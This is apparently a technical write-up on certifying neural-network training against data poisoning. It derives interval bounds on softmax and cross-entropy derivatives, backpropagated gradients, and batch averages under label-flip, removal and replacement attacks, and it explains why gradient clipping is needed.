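The label y is a list with 1 for the true class and 0 for every other class. The cross-entropy loss is −Σ_i y_i · log p_i, where p_i is the predicted probability of class i, and its derivative with respect to logit i is p_i − y_i. Once we have bounds on the probabilities, we subtract the label to get bounds on the derivative.

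Applying interval arithmetic directly to the fraction causes dependency loss, since ŷ_i appears in both the numerator and the denominator. Dividing both by exp(ŷ_i) gives

p_i = 1 / (1 + Σ_(j≠i) exp(ŷ_j − ŷ_i))

The term for class i itself has become exp(ŷ_i − ŷ_i) = 1, whatever the logit is. The probability rises with the class's own logit and falls with every other one. If logit j lies in [l_j, u_j], the smallest probability therefore combines the lowest value of logit i with the highest values of the others, and the largest probability does the opposite:

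lower end: 1 / (1 + Σ_(j≠i) exp(u_j − l_i))

upper end: 1 / (1 + Σ_(j≠i) exp(l_j − u_i))

Each end of the interval occurs at a corner of the box of logits, so no narrower interval is valid for that box. For two logits in [0, 1], the ends are 1/(1 + e) = 0.269 and 1/(1 + 1/e) = 0.731.

The appendix of the first AGT paper by Sosnin and colleagues has a looser formula. Its sum includes a term for class i itself, exp(u_i − l_i) in the lower end and exp(l_i − u_i) in the upper end, which treats one logit as being at both ends of its interval at once. For two logits in [0, 1], the formula gives [0.184, 1.359]. This interval is sound, but its upper end exceeds 1, the largest value a probability can take. Wider logit intervals make the bound much looser, and for two logits in [0, 5] the upper end is about 74. The bound on the derivative then loses the natural limit that makes cross-entropy attractive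 for this kind of analysis.

Lorenz and colleagues present this formula as the naive bound and prove the tight one. Sosnin and colleagues also give the tight bound in their longer account of AGT, which is the better source for an implementation. The difference matters most when there are few classes, because the class's own term is then a large part of the sum. For ten logits in [0, 1], the tight interval is [0.039, 0.232] and the naive one is [0.037, 0.272].

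### Avoiding overflow and division by zero

Computers can't safely evaluate these formulas as written. Lorenz and colleagues point out that exp(z) overflows to infinity for z above 88 and becomes 0 for z below −104. These are the limits of 32-bit floating-point arithmetic. Training with bounds is especially sensitive to this, because the ends of a wide interval can be far from any logit in the nominal run.

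The standard remedy for a single list of logits is to subtract the largest one, a, from all of them. Softmax does not change, because the factor exp(−a) cancels. Software usually computes its logarithm directly:

log p_i = (ŷ_i − a) − log Σ_j exp(ŷ_j − a)

The largest term in the sum is now exp(0) = 1, so the sum lies between 1 and m and its logarithm is harmless.

For intervals, the lower and upper bounds use different lists of logits, and each needs its own offset. For class i, *FullCert* uses

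a = the largest of l_i and all u_j with j ≠ i, for the lower end

b = the largest of u_i and all l_j with j ≠ i, for the upper end

The lower bound on log p_i is then (l_i − a) − log(exp(l_i − a) + Σ_(j≠i) exp(u_j − a)). Swapping l and u and replacing a with b gives the upper bound.

One offset isn't enough when, for example, the first logit is exactly 0 and the second lies in [0, 200]. The lower end for class 1 uses the logits 0 and 200, so a = 200 and log p_1 = −200. The upper end uses the logits 0 and 0, so b = 0 and p_1 = 1/2. If we used the offset 200 for the upper end too, both exponentials would be exp(−200), which the computer rounds to 0, and the fraction would be 0/0.

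Separate offsets prevent these failures but do not remove ordinary rounding error. Strict soundness requires rounding the ends of an interval outwards. Lorenz and colleagues acknowledge that PyTorch, which their software uses, does not support this, but they expect the effect to be negligible in practice.

### What a possible label flip does

If the attacker can change a sample's class, each entry of the label may be 0 or 1. The derivative for class i then lies in

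[p_i,L − 1, p_i,U]

where p_i,L and p_i,U are the ends of the interval for p_i. The width is p_i,U − p_i,L + 1, exactly 1 more than with a known label. The extra 1 does not depend on ε, the weights or the logits. For two logits in [0, 1], the interval goes from width 0.462 to [−0.731, 0.731], which has width 1.462. The sign is lost as well. With a known label, the derivative is never positive for the true class and never negative for the others, but after a possible flip it can be either.

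The binary case works the same way. If A's poisoned output is a logit, its derivative is in [−0.420, −0.326] for label 1 and in [0.580, 0.674] for label 0. The interval must cover both ranges and the gap between them, so it is [−0.420, 0.674]. A change in features would have to move the probability nearly all the way from 0 to 1 to widen the interval this much.

Sosnin and colleagues saw the effect in a small classifier with 128 hidden neurons, trained to separate two interleaving half-moons of points. Allowing 5 flipped labels per batch gave bounds about as wide as allowing 200 samples with altered features. But label flips are not always so much more damaging. When they fine-tuned a classifier on retinal scans, the certified accuracy fell to that of the pre-trained model at about 600 flipped labels per batch. Feature changes of ε = 0.02 had a similar effect at about 500 samples. Each image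 has 784 features, and small changes to all of them can add up to a wide interval at the output.

Knowing which classes the attacker can exchange narrows the derivative. Sosnin and colleagues suggest using the label interval [0, 1] only for the affected classes. Take three logits in [0, 1], a sample of class 1, and an attacker who may only be able to relabel class 1 as class 2:

| Derivative for | No flip | Flip from 1 to 2 only | Any flip |
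|---|---|---|---|
| Class 1 | [−0.845, −0.424] | [−0.845, 0.576] | [−0.845, 0.576] |
| Class 2 | [0.155, 0.576] | [−0.845, 0.576] | [−0.845, 0.576] |
| Class 3 | [0.155, 0.576] | [0.155, 0.576] | [−0.845, 0.576] |

A sample of class 3 needs no extra width under this restricted attack. The restricted bound still includes impossible labels, such as one with a 1 for both class 1 and class 2. One could avoid this by running the backward pass separately for each possible label and enclosing all the results at the end, but the amount of computation grows with the number of labels.

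The hinge loss uses the labels −1 and 1. For an output between −1 and 1, flipping the label from 1 to −1 changes the derivative from −1 to 1, so the interval widens by 2 to [−1, 1]. In the longer account of AGT, Sosnin and colleagues give [0, 1] as the interval for a perturbed hinge label. Taken literally, this would put the derivative in [−1, 0] and leave out its value for the flipped label. The safe method is to apply the three cases to each label and enclose both results.

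### Why straight lines fit softmax badly

The tight softmax bounds are constants, so they don't show how the probability varies with the logits. Linear bounds would keep some of this relationship, but Sosnin and colleagues warn that they may be orders of magnitude looser than using 0 and 1 as bounds. They cite *Convex Bounds on the Softmax Function with Applications to Robustness Verification* (Wei, Wu and colleagues, 2023).

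A two-class example shows how this can happen. Let both logits lie in [0, 5] and let d be the second minus the first, so that d lies in [−5, 5] and p_1 = 1/q with q = 1 + e^d. To get a linear lower bound on p_1, we first use the tangent to 1/q at q = 2, where the two logits are equal. The curve lies above its tangents, so p_1 ≥ 1 − q/4. We then replace q with a linear upper bound, using the fact that e^d lies below the straight line joining its endpoints on [−5, 5]. The resulting lower bound on p_1 is about −17.8 at d = 0 and −36.4 at d = 5. The true probabilities there are 0.5 and 0.007, so the constant 0 is a far better lower bound.

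Choosing the tangent at the middle of the range of q instead keeps the lower bound between 0 and 0.03, which is sensible but hardly better than the constant 0. Over a wide range, softmax is nearly flat at both ends and steep in between, so a straight line cannot approximate it closely.

Wei and colleagues instead use curved bounds, convex below and concave above, and find them tighter than the linear bounds in earlier work on verifying transformers. Convex optimisation can use these bounds, but CROWN's backward calculation needs linear ones.

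### Why several classes are harder than two

Sosnin and colleagues list multi-class cross-entropy among the losses with loose interval bounds and report weaker guarantees for it than for regression or binary classification. The softmax bound above is exact for a box of logits, so the looseness must come from enclosing the logits in a box and from treating the derivatives separately.

Softmax depends only on the differences between logits. Suppose both logits of a two-class network equal the same hidden value in [0, 1]. The probabilities are then always 0.5, but the box bounds each logit separately, so the bound on each probability is [0.269, 0.731]. A binary classifier with a single logit avoids this problem because its output already represents the difference. Each additional class adds another logit that shares hidden units with the rest.

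The derivatives for all classes must also add up to 0, because the probabilities add up to 1 and so do the label entries. In the three-class example without a flip, the separate intervals allow any sum from −0.534 to 0.728. Backpropagation multiplies these derivatives by weights and adds them, so ignoring this constraint widens the bounds on the gradients of the earlier layers. A possible flip widens them further, because it adds 1 to the width of the derivative's interval for every class the attacker might involve, while a single-logit classifier has only one such interval.

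Several published experiments avoid the difficulty by using only two classes. Sosnin and colleagues merged the four classes of the retinal scans into normal and abnormal, and Lorenz and colleagues tested *FullCert* on two half-moons and on handwritten 1s and 7s. Certified results on such tasks are therefore a poor guide to how well the same bounds would work with ten classes.

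## Bounding the gradients computed by backpropagation

Backpropagation uses only addition, multiplication and the derivative of ReLU, so interval arithmetic can bound each step from the loss derivative to the gradient for every weight and bias. In the running example, the intervals were exact up to this point but are now too wide, because backpropagation multiplies the loss derivative by weights and hidden values that were used to compute it.

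### The interval recursion

Let g_k be the derivative of the loss with respect to ẑ_k, the values of layer k before the ReLU. At the last layer, g_K is the loss derivative at the output. Backpropagation then computes

gradient for W_k: g_k · z_(k−1)ᵀ

gradient for b_k: g_k

next derivative: g_(k−1) = s_(k−1) ∘ (W_kᵀ · g_k)

The symbol ᵀ denotes the transpose, and ∘ denotes entry-by-entry multiplication. The vector s_(k−1) holds the ReLU derivatives of layer k−1, which are 1 for active units and 0 for inactive ones. The recursion stops at the first layer because training does not need the gradient for the input.

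In the interval version, the weights come from the parameter box, and each switch depends on the range [l, u] of the unit's ẑ:

If l > 0, the switch is {1}.

If u < 0, the switch is {0}.

Otherwise, the switch is [0, 1].

The forward pass therefore has to store the intervals for ẑ and z at every hidden layer. The interval for ẑ determines the switches, and the weight gradients use the interval for z. The input interval counts as the interval for z_0. Since z = ReLU(ẑ), software can store only the interval for ẑ and recompute the one for z. Under bounded poisoning, the clean and poisoned versions of a sample each need their own backward pass. For removal and replacement, Sosnin and colleagues need only the pass with clean inputs, because the original samples never change and only the weights are uncertain.

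Each weight gradient is a single product of two intervals, so the endpoint rule takes little computation and gives the product's exact range over those intervals. Rump's method is faster for the matrix product W_kᵀ · g_k, where both factors can have either sign.

Running ordinary backpropagation at the corners of the parameter box would not give a sound bound. For the clean sample A, the gradient for w1 is −0.512 when both weights are at their lower ends, −0.408 when both are at their upper ends, and −0.552 and −0.448 at the other two corners. But at w1 = 0.9 and w2 = 5/9, which is not a corner, the gradient is about −0.556, lower than at any corner.

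Automatic differentiation, the software that normally runs backpropagation, doesn't bound the gradient either. Applied to the upper bound on ŷ, it computes how fast that bound changes as an endpoint changes. Lorenz and colleagues could not reuse PyTorch's automatic differentiation because it expects ordinary arrays of numbers, so they wrote their own library, BoundFlow, with interval versions of the layers and their gradients.

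### The derivative at zero and other activations

ReLU has no derivative at 0, but software must return a value there, and PyTorch returns 0. Sosnin and colleagues bound the switch by [H(l), H(u)], where H is the step function that jumps from 0 to 1 at zero. This is sound only if H(0) is the value the training software uses. Suppose a unit's inputs and bias are all 0, so ẑ is 0. This can happen early in training when biases start at zero. If training uses 0 for the derivative and the bound uses H(0) = 1, the bound is {1}, which excludes the true value of 0. The weight gradients are 0 in either case, because the inputs are 0, but the bias gradient may be wrong. Using [0, 1] whenever the range includes 0, as in the rule above, avoids the problem.

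A certificate for a training run has to cover the gradients that backpropagation returns in that run, and these can differ from the mathematical derivative. For nonsmooth functions, the usual choice of mathematical derivative is the Clarke subdifferential, which *Provably Correct Automatic Subdifferentiation for Qualified Programs* (2018) defines as the convex hull of the limits of gradients at nearby points where the function is differentiable. For ReLU at 0 it is the interval [0, 1]. The chain rule can fail for such sets. For example, ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x) equals x, so its derivative is 1 everywhere, but backpropagation with a ReLU derivative of 0 at zero returns 0 at x = 0. *On the numerical reliability of nonsmooth autodiff* (2024) also notes that the set of values backpropagation can return is not always a Clarke subdifferential. For ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x) at 0, the interval rule gives [0,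 1] + [0, 1] = [0, 2], which contains both the returned value 0 and the true derivative 1.

Other activation functions need more care because their derivatives may rise and then fall. The sigmoid's derivative on [−1, 1] is 0.197 at both endpoints but 0.25 at 0, so evaluating only the endpoints would give a zero-width interval that misses almost every value. The correct upper bound is 0.25 if the input range includes 0, and otherwise the larger of the two endpoint values. The lower bound is always the smaller endpoint value.

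### The per-sample gradients of the running example

For the clean sample A, the loss derivative lies in [−1.28, −0.68] and the hidden value in [0.9, 1.1]. Their product bounds the gradient for w2 by [−1.408, −0.612]. The gradient for w1 is the product of the loss derivative, w2, the switch and the input. Since w2 lies in [0.4, 0.6], the switch is {1} and the input is 1, this gradient lies in [−0.768, −0.272].

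The poisoned sample B has a loss derivative in [−2, −1.802] and a hidden value in [0, 0.165], so the gradient for w2 lies in [−0.33, 0]. The gradient for w1 takes three multiplications:

by w2: [−2, −1.802] · [0.4, 0.6] = [−1.2, −0.7208]

by the switch: [−1.2, −0.7208] · [0, 1] = [−1.2, 0]

by the input: [−1.2, 0] · [−0.05, 0.15] = [−0.18, 0.06]

The table compares all eight intervals with the exact ranges, which come from minimising and maximising each gradient over the weights and inputs together. The last column is the width of the interval divided by the width of the exact range.

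| Sample | Weight | Interval arithmetic | Exact range | Width ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, clean | w1 | [−0.768, −0.272] | [−0.556, −0.408] | 3.4 |
| A, clean | w2 | [−1.408, −0.612] | [−1.232, −0.748] | 1.6 |
| A, poisoned | w1 | [−0.892, −0.197] | [−0.556, −0.362] | 3.6 |
| A, poisoned | w2 | [−1.636, −0.444] | [−1.249, −0.663] | 2.0 |
| B, clean | w1 | [−0.0589, −0.0387] | [−0.0584, −0.0391] | 1.05 |
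| B, clean | w2 | [−0.1080, −0.0870] | [−0.1076, −0.0876] | 1.05 |
| B, poisoned | w1 | [−0.18, 0.06] | [−0.165, 0] | 1.5 |
| B, poisoned | w2 | [−0.33, 0] | [−0.308, 0] | 1.07 |

Ignoring the connection between the loss derivative and the weights loosens the bounds for the clean B only slightly. B's input is so small that the output hardly changes with the weights, so the loss derivative is nearly constant.

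### Where the backward pass loses dependencies

Sosnin and colleagues bound the forward pass, the loss derivative and the backward pass independently, so their bounds allow any quantity that affects more than one of these stages to take a different value in each.

Weights are one such quantity. For the clean A, the gradient for w1 is 2(w1·w2 − 1)·w2, in which w2 appears twice, once through the output and once through the transposed weight matrix. The computed lower end, −0.768, is a loss derivative of −1.28 multiplied by w2 = 0.6, but the loss derivative is −1.28 only when w2 = 0.4. Raising w2 brings the output closer to the label, which shrinks the loss derivative, and also multiplies that derivative by a larger number. These two effects largely cancel, but interval arithmetic takes the worst case of each separately.

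A narrower parameter box can make the overestimation worse relative to the exact range. With w1 in [0.99, 1.01] and w2 in [0.49, 0.51], the interval for the gradient for w1 is about 4.8 times as wide as the exact range, compared with 3.4 times for the original box. The two effects of w2 cancel at the midpoint, so the true gradient hardly depends on w2 over a small box.

The gradient for w2, 2(w2·h − 1)·h, also uses the hidden value h twice, first to compute the output and then to multiply the loss derivative. For the clean A, this loosens the bound less than the repeated use of w2 does in the gradient for w1, because h varies by only 10% around its midpoint and w2 varies by 20%.

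When the attacker poisons A, the gradient for w1 also contains the input x twice. One can measure the two losses by computing the range while keeping some of the repeated quantities linked:

| Quantities kept linked | Width of the bound on the gradient for w1 |
|---|---|
| None | 0.695 |
| x only | 0.556 |
| w2 only | 0.383 |
| x and w2 | 0.194 |

Most of the excess comes from w2, but removing all of it requires linking both.

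The positive end of the poisoned B's interval, 0.06, comes from combining an input of −0.05 with a switch of 1. This combination is impossible because every permitted w1 is positive, so a negative input always turns the unit off and makes the gradient 0. No poisoned input can give a positive gradient for w1, so a step on this sample can never lower w1, even though the interval includes positive gradients, which would lower it.

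Treating the two states separately removes the error. If the unit is off, the gradient is 0. If it is on, x cannot be negative, so x lies in [0, 0.15] and the gradient lies in [−0.18, 0], which also covers the first case. This works less well with several inputs, because the unit can be on while one input is negative, as long as the others outweigh it, and the true gradient may then be positive. From the second layer onwards, this sign error cannot occur, because each layer's inputs are hidden values, which are never negative.

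An undecided switch has width 1 however narrow the range of ẑ is. A unit with ẑ in [−0.001, 0.001] adds almost no uncertainty to the forward pass, but in the backward pass it widens the derivative's interval to include 0. A few such units can therefore affect the gradient bounds more than one would expect from their small hidden values.

In larger networks, the bounds can also be loose because the same derivative can travel back along several paths. Suppose a hidden unit feeds two later units with weights 1 and −1, both later units are on, and each passes its value to the output with weight 1. If g is the derivative of the loss with respect to the output, the derivative returning to the first unit is g − g = 0. But interval arithmetic bounds the two terms separately, so if g lies in [−1.28, −0.68], it gives [−0.6, 0.6].

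Even exact intervals for each gradient would not capture how the gradients vary together. In the running example, w1 times the gradient for w1 always equals w2 times the gradient for w2, since both equal the loss derivative times the output. The box formed by these intervals includes combinations of gradients that violate this equation. Keeping such relationships requires a domain with shared symbols, such as affine forms.

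### Why AGT uses intervals for the backward pass

Loose linear bounds on softmax are one reason why AGT uses only IBP in the backward pass. Straight lines also bound the ReLU derivative poorly. For the poisoned B, ẑ lies in [−0.055, 0.165], and the derivative jumps from 0 to 1 at zero. An upper line that is 0 at the left end must reach 1 at zero, so it rises to 4 at the right end. A lower line that is 1 at the right end and passes through 0 at zero falls to −1/3 at the left end. The constants 0 and 1 are much better bounds on the derivative by itself. CROWN could use these constants as its lines, but it would then lose the link between the derivative and ẑ, which is the main reason for using lines.

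Multiplication adds to the difficulty because nearly every backward step multiplies two uncertain numbers. Each such product would need its own linear bounds, whereas an interval product needs only its endpoints.

CROWN remains useful in the forward pass because its tighter intervals improve several parts of the backward pass. A narrower output interval gives a narrower loss derivative, and narrower hidden values give narrower weight gradients. CROWN can also determine a switch that IBP leaves undecided. In the earlier network, one input in [0.9, 1.1] feeds hidden units computing 2x and x. If another hidden unit computes their difference minus 0.8, IBP bounds its ẑ within [−0.1, 0.5], so the switch could be 0 or 1. CROWN gives [0.1, 0.3], so the switch is 1.

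How well this combination works depends on how many switches the forward bounds can settle and how strongly the same weights affect both passes.

### Earlier bounds on derivatives

The interval recursion in AGT extends a method from *Robust Explanation Constraints for Neural Networks* (Wicker, Heo and colleagues, 2022), which studies explanations that rank input features by the gradient of the loss with respect to the input. Small changes to the input or the weights can alter these explanations greatly, so Wicker, Heo and colleagues bounded the input gradient over a box of inputs, a box of weights or both. They used the same midpoint-radius product as Rump and estimated that the method takes as much computation as four forward passes. To bound a training step, Sosnin and colleagues added bounds on the gradients for the weights and biases. The 2022 paper prints the largest product as the lower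 bound and the smallest as the upper bound, so anyone implementing its recursion has to swap them.

Wicker and colleagues also trained networks to have narrow bounds by adding the total width of the input-gradient intervals to the loss. If that width is zero, the input gradient is constant over the box, so the network behaves like a linear function there. On images of skin conditions and chest X-rays, the certificates were useful only for networks trained this way, and test accuracy fell by 5% and 3% respectively. On handwritten digits, accuracy fell by about 2% for each 0.01 increase in the input range used for training.

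The ordinarily trained network for chest X-rays resisted the attacks that Wicker and colleagues tried, but they could not certify it. This shows that their method struggled with networks that had not been trained for it, though it does not measure how loose the bounds were, because failed attacks do not prove a network safe. In the retinal-scan experiment with AGT, Sosnin and colleagues pre-trained the network with the procedure of Wicker and colleagues before fine-tuning it on possibly poisoned data. The certified accuracy they report may therefore be higher than it would be after ordinary pre-training.

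Outside machine learning, researchers have bounded the derivatives of general programs. *Tractable higher-order under-approximating AE extensions for non-linear systems* (2021) combines automatic differentiation with affine arithmetic, which uses the same symbol wherever the same uncertainty appears. One evaluation gives a formula for the derivatives that is valid over a box of inputs. Restricting the symbols to part of the box gives tighter bounds there without differentiating again.

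In *Synthesizing Precise Static Analyzers for Automatic Differentiation*, Laurel, Qian and colleagues (2023) try to reduce the precision lost by bounding one operation at a time. Derivative programs are especially prone to this loss because they can have two to five times as many nonlinear operations as the original program. The product rule turns one multiplication into two, a division becomes four nonlinear operations, and every nonlinear function adds its derivative and another multiplication.

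Bounding a group of operations together can give a much tighter interval than bounding each one separately. For example, the sigmoid's derivative is σ(1 − σ), and for inputs in [−1, 1] both σ and 1 − σ lie in [0.269, 0.731]. Multiplying these intervals gives [0.072, 0.534], which is almost nine times as wide as the derivative's actual range of [0.197, 0.25].

Pasado, a tool by Laurel and colleagues, bounds the whole expression produced by the chain, product or quotient rule at once. It evaluates the expression at sample points in the given ranges and fits a plane to the results by linear regression. It then finds the largest distance between the plane and the true expression, and shifts the plane up and down by that distance to get upper and lower bounds. Finding this distance would normally be a hard optimisation problem, but Laurel and colleagues prove that checking mainly points on the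 boundary of the ranges is enough. The method works with intervals and zonotopes, and for derivatives computed forwards or backwards.

For the largest convolutional network tested, Pasado's bound on how fast the output can change near an input was up to 2,750 times as precise as that of an earlier zonotope analysis. The average improvement was much smaller, between 1.31 and 2.81 times, for models of climate, chemistry and finance based on differential equations. In one climate model, Pasado proved over 12 time steps that a higher starting temperature always leads to a higher final one, which earlier methods were not precise enough to show. The bounds still loosened with each additional time step, as they do over repeated training steps. None of these case studies bounds the weights of a network during training.

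The same idea would tighten the running example. The gradient for w2 is 2(w2·h − y)·h, and treating this as one function of w2 and h gives the exact range for all four cases in the table. With more hidden units, the output also includes the other units' contributions, whose sum R lies in some interval [R_L, R_U]. For the weight w on a hidden value h, the gradient becomes 2(w·h + R − y)·h. Because h is never negative, this gradient never decreases as w or R increases, so its minimum uses the lower ends of w and R, and its maximum uses the upper ends. With w and R fixed, the gradient is a quadratic in h, whose extreme values lie at the ends of h's range or at the turning point. This takes only a few more operations per weight than the ordinary interval product, but the gain shrinks as the layer gets wider, because each hidden unit then accounts for a smaller share of the output.

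## Averaging over a batch and clipping when some samples are poisoned

The backward pass gives an interval for every entry of every per-sample gradient. A training step uses the average of these gradients, so we must bound this average when the attacker can alter, remove or replace up to n of the b samples in the batch. A parameter box needs one interval per parameter, so we can work on one parameter at a time.

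For a given parameter, let [L_i, U_i] bound the gradient of sample i with its original data, and let [L′_i, U′_i] bound it over every permitted alteration of that sample. Both intervals hold for all weights in the incoming box. Sosnin and colleagues derive a separate averaging rule for each threat model. The proofs below cover the upper bounds, and the lower bounds follow by reversing the inequalities.

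### Bounded poisoning

Averaging the poisoned intervals of all b samples would be sound, but it would allow the attacker to alter the whole batch. To use the limit n, start from the clean bounds and add only the n largest increases that poisoning can cause:

upper end: (1/b) · (Σ_i U_i + sum of the n largest values of U′_i − U_i)

lower end: (1/b) · (Σ_i L_i + sum of the n smallest values of L′_i − L_i)

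To prove the upper end, fix any weights in the box and any permitted batch, and let S be the set of altered samples. We can assume that S has exactly n members, because an alteration may leave a sample unchanged. Each sample outside S contributes at most U_i to the sum of the gradients, and each sample in S at most U′_i. The sum is therefore at most Σ_i U_i plus the total of U′_i − U_i over S, and that total is at most the sum of the n largest values of U′_i − U_i. If n exceeds b, the rule uses b in place of n.

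In the running example, n = 1 and b = 2, so the rule compares the two samples and keeps the worse one at each end.

| | w1, lower end | w1, upper end | w2, lower end | w2, upper end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of the clean bounds | −0.8269 | −0.3107 | −1.5160 | −0.6990 |
| Change if A is poisoned | −0.1243 | 0.0747 | −0.2279 | 0.1681 |
| Change if B is poisoned | −0.1211 | 0.0987 | −0.2220 | 0.0870 |
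| Averaged bound | −0.4756 | −0.1060 | −0.8720 | −0.2655 |

The averaged gradient therefore lies in [−0.4756, −0.1060] for w1 and in [−0.8720, −0.2655] for w2. If we treated both samples as poisoned, the intervals would be [−0.5362, −0.0686] and [−0.9830, −0.2219], about a quarter wider. The difference is small because one sample is half of this batch. With n = 100 and b = 10,000, the rule applies the extra width to only 1% of the samples.

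### Different worst samples for different weights

Poisoning sample B gives the highest upper end for w1, and poisoning sample A gives the highest for w2, but the attacker can poison only one of them. Poisoning A gives upper ends of −0.1180 for w1 and −0.2655 for w2, while poisoning B gives −0.1060 and −0.3060. The box therefore includes the corner (−0.1060, −0.2655), which no permitted attack can reach.

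Each interval is still as narrow as the per-sample bounds allow, because some choice of sample produces each end. The error appears when a later calculation combines several parameters. For example, the box allows the two averaged gradients to sum to −0.3715, but the largest sum with a single poisoned sample is −0.3834.

The error can be far larger in a model with many parameters. Suppose a linear model with 100 weights and a squared-error loss is trained on 100 samples. In each sample, a different feature is 1 and the rest are 0, so each sample affects only one weight. An attacker who can change a single label by ν can change the averaged gradient of only one weight, by 2ν/100. The rule adds this change to the intervals of all 100 weights, so the box contains points that the attacker could reach only by poisoning every sample. Sosnin and colleagues acknowledge that the bound is loose because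 the n worst samples are unlikely to be the same for every parameter.

Computing a separate box for each choice of samples would avoid the problem, but there are more than 10²⁴¹ ways to choose 100 samples from 10,000. Exact constraint programs can instead use binary variables to select one set of samples for all parameters.

Averaging loosens the bounds in a second way, even without an attack, because all samples in a batch use the same weights but may reach their bounds at different ones. The exact upper ends of the clean gradients for w1 are −0.408 for A and −0.0391 for B, which average to −0.2236. But A reaches its upper end at w2 = 0.6 and B at w2 = 0.4. With shared weights, the average never exceeds −0.2330. Averaging the computed clean bounds gives −0.1553, so most of the looseness here comes from the per-sample intervals.

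### Removal

If the attacker can remove up to n samples, the average of the remaining gradients has these bounds:

upper end: average of the b − n largest U_i

lower end: average of the b − n smallest L_i

Suppose the attacker removes m samples, where m is at most n and n is less than b. The average of the remaining gradients is at most the average of the b − m largest upper bounds. Dropping the smallest number from a list never lowers its average, so the average of the remaining gradients is also at most the average of the b − n largest upper bounds.

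The selection must use signed values. Sosnin and colleagues describe it as sorting "by magnitude", but their proofs sort from the largest signed value to the smallest, and only this gives a sound bound. For w1 in the running example, the clean upper ends are −0.272 for A and −0.0387 for B. Sorting by magnitude would select A and give an upper end of −0.272. But if the attacker removes A, only B remains, and its gradient at the midpoint of the box is −0.04875, which is above that bound. One line of the proof for removal also sums over all b samples instead of b − n, though the theorem has the correct sum.

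With one sample removed, the intervals are [−0.7680, −0.0387] for w1 and [−1.4080, −0.0870] for w2, roughly twice as wide as under bounded poisoning. In contrast, removal gave the tightest bounds of the four threat models Sosnin and colleagues compared when they trained a logistic regression model on 3,000 points from two half-moons, with all the points in one batch. Their explanation is that removal involves only gradients already in the batch, while altered features or labels require a worst case over new data. Removal isn't tighter in general, because its effect depends on how much the gradients in the batch differ, and the effect of bounded poisoning depends on ε and ν. Removal gives wider intervals in the running example because A and B have very different gradients and ε is small.

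### Why replacement requires clipping

Suppose training does not clip gradients and the attacker replaces B with a sample that has x = 1 and y = 1,000. At the midpoint of the box, the new sample's gradient for w2 is 2 · (0.5 − 1,000) · 1 = −1,999. Averaging this with A's gradient of −1 gives −1,000, so one step with a learning rate of 0.1 moves w2 from 0.5 to 100.5. The larger the label, the further w2 moves, so no finite interval is sound.

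Elementwise clipping cuts every entry of every per-sample gradient to the range from −κ to κ. Clipping preserves order, so we can bound a clipped entry exactly by clipping both ends of its interval. With L_i and U_i now denoting the clipped bounds, the rule for replacement is:

upper end: (1/b) · (sum of the b − n largest U_i + n·κ)

lower end: (1/b) · (sum of the b − n smallest L_i − n·κ)

For the proof, we can again assume the attacker replaces exactly n samples, because replacing a sample with itself changes nothing. The b − n remaining original samples contribute at most the sum of the b − n largest upper bounds, and each new sample contributes at most κ.

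Training has to clip each sample's gradient before averaging. If it clipped only the average, a single sample with an extreme label could push the clipped average to κ or −κ, whatever the rest of the batch contained.

With κ = 0.5, A's clean interval for w1 becomes [−0.5, −0.272]. Its interval for w2, [−1.408, −0.612], lies entirely below −0.5, so clipping reduces it to the single point −0.5. B's intervals do not change. For w1, the upper end is (−0.0387 + 0.5)/2 = 0.2307 and the lower end is (−0.5 − 0.5)/2 = −0.5. The same calculation gives [−0.5, 0.2065] for w2. The table compares the threat models with and without clipping.

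| Threat (n = 1) | w1, no clipping | w2, no clipping | w1, κ = 0.5 | w2, κ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No poisoning in this batch | [−0.4135, −0.1553] | [−0.7580, −0.3495] | [−0.2795, −0.1553] | [−0.3040, −0.2935] |
| Bounded poisoning | [−0.4756, −0.1060] | [−0.8720, −0.2655] | [−0.3400, −0.1060] | [−0.4150, −0.2500] |
| Removal | [−0.7680, −0.0387] | [−1.4080, −0.0870] | [−0.5, −0.0387] | [−0.5, −0.0870] |
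| Replacement | No finite bound | No finite bound | [−0.5, 0.2307] | [−0.5, 0.2065] |

Clipping is optional for bounded poisoning, but here it makes the interval for w2 almost four times narrower.

The replacement intervals are wide mainly because the attack is strong. If the attacker replaces A with a sample whose clipped gradient for w1 is 0.5, the average can reach about 0.230, almost the computed upper end. Replacing B with a sample whose clipped gradient is −0.5 can produce the lower end exactly. An attacker who can replace half the batch with arbitrary samples can reverse the direction the weights move.

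The box still contains impossible combinations, such as one averaged gradient pushed up and the other pushed down. No injected sample can have both effects because, as before, each weight times its gradient gives the same product, and both weights are positive.

### Why the nominal run must clip too

At the midpoint of the box, the average gradient for w2 on clean data is −0.54875 without clipping. This is outside the replacement interval [−0.5, 0.2065], so the bound doesn't contain the unclipped step even when no data is poisoned. Clipping changes A's gradient to −0.5 and the average to −0.29875, which is inside the interval.

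The bound is guaranteed to hold only if training clips every per-sample gradient. Sosnin and colleagues therefore apply the same clipping operation in the nominal update as in the bounds. They can certify an existing training procedure without changing it under bounded poisoning, but replacement requires adding clipping if the procedure doesn't already use it.

### When the numbers of removed and added samples differ

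The replacement rule divides by b, which assumes that the attacker adds as many samples as he removes. Ooi's *Improved Ensemble-Based Certified Defenses Against Data Poisoning* allows up to K removals and up to K additions, so the batch size may change. The same interval also covers this case.

Suppose the attacker removes r samples and adds a, with both numbers at most n. The new batch average is a weighted average of the remaining originals and the new samples, where the new samples have weight a/(b − r + a). The remaining originals average at most the removal bound, and the new samples average at most κ. Clipping keeps the removal bound at or below κ, so the bound on the new batch average is largest when the new samples have the most weight. This happens at r = a = n, where their weight is n/b, and gives the replacement bound. The replacement interval therefore always contains the removal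 interval for the same κ.

However, the other samples must stay in their original batches. In many training programs, inserting a record near the start of the dataset would shift every later sample and could change batches that contain no poisoned data.

### Clipping by Euclidean norm

Private training and many other procedures clip by Euclidean norm instead. They multiply the whole per-sample gradient g by

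s = min(1, κ/‖g‖)

which shortens g to length κ if it is longer and leaves it unchanged otherwise. At the midpoint of the box, A's gradient is (−0.5, −1), with length 1.118. Norm clipping with κ = 0.5 scales it to (−0.224, −0.447), which points in the same direction. Elementwise clipping gives (−0.5, −0.5), which does not.

Sosnin and colleagues chose elementwise clipping because it suits interval bounds better. They do not derive an interval for norm clipping, but one follows from the bounds on the entries. Let each entry g_j lie in a known interval, and define

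N_L = √(Σ_j smallest value of g_j²)

N_U = √(Σ_j largest value of g_j²)

The smallest value of g_j² is 0 if the interval contains 0, and otherwise it comes from the end nearer to 0. The largest comes from the end farther away. The length of the gradient lies in [N_L, N_U], so the scaling factor lies in

[min(1, κ/N_U), min(1, κ/N_L)]

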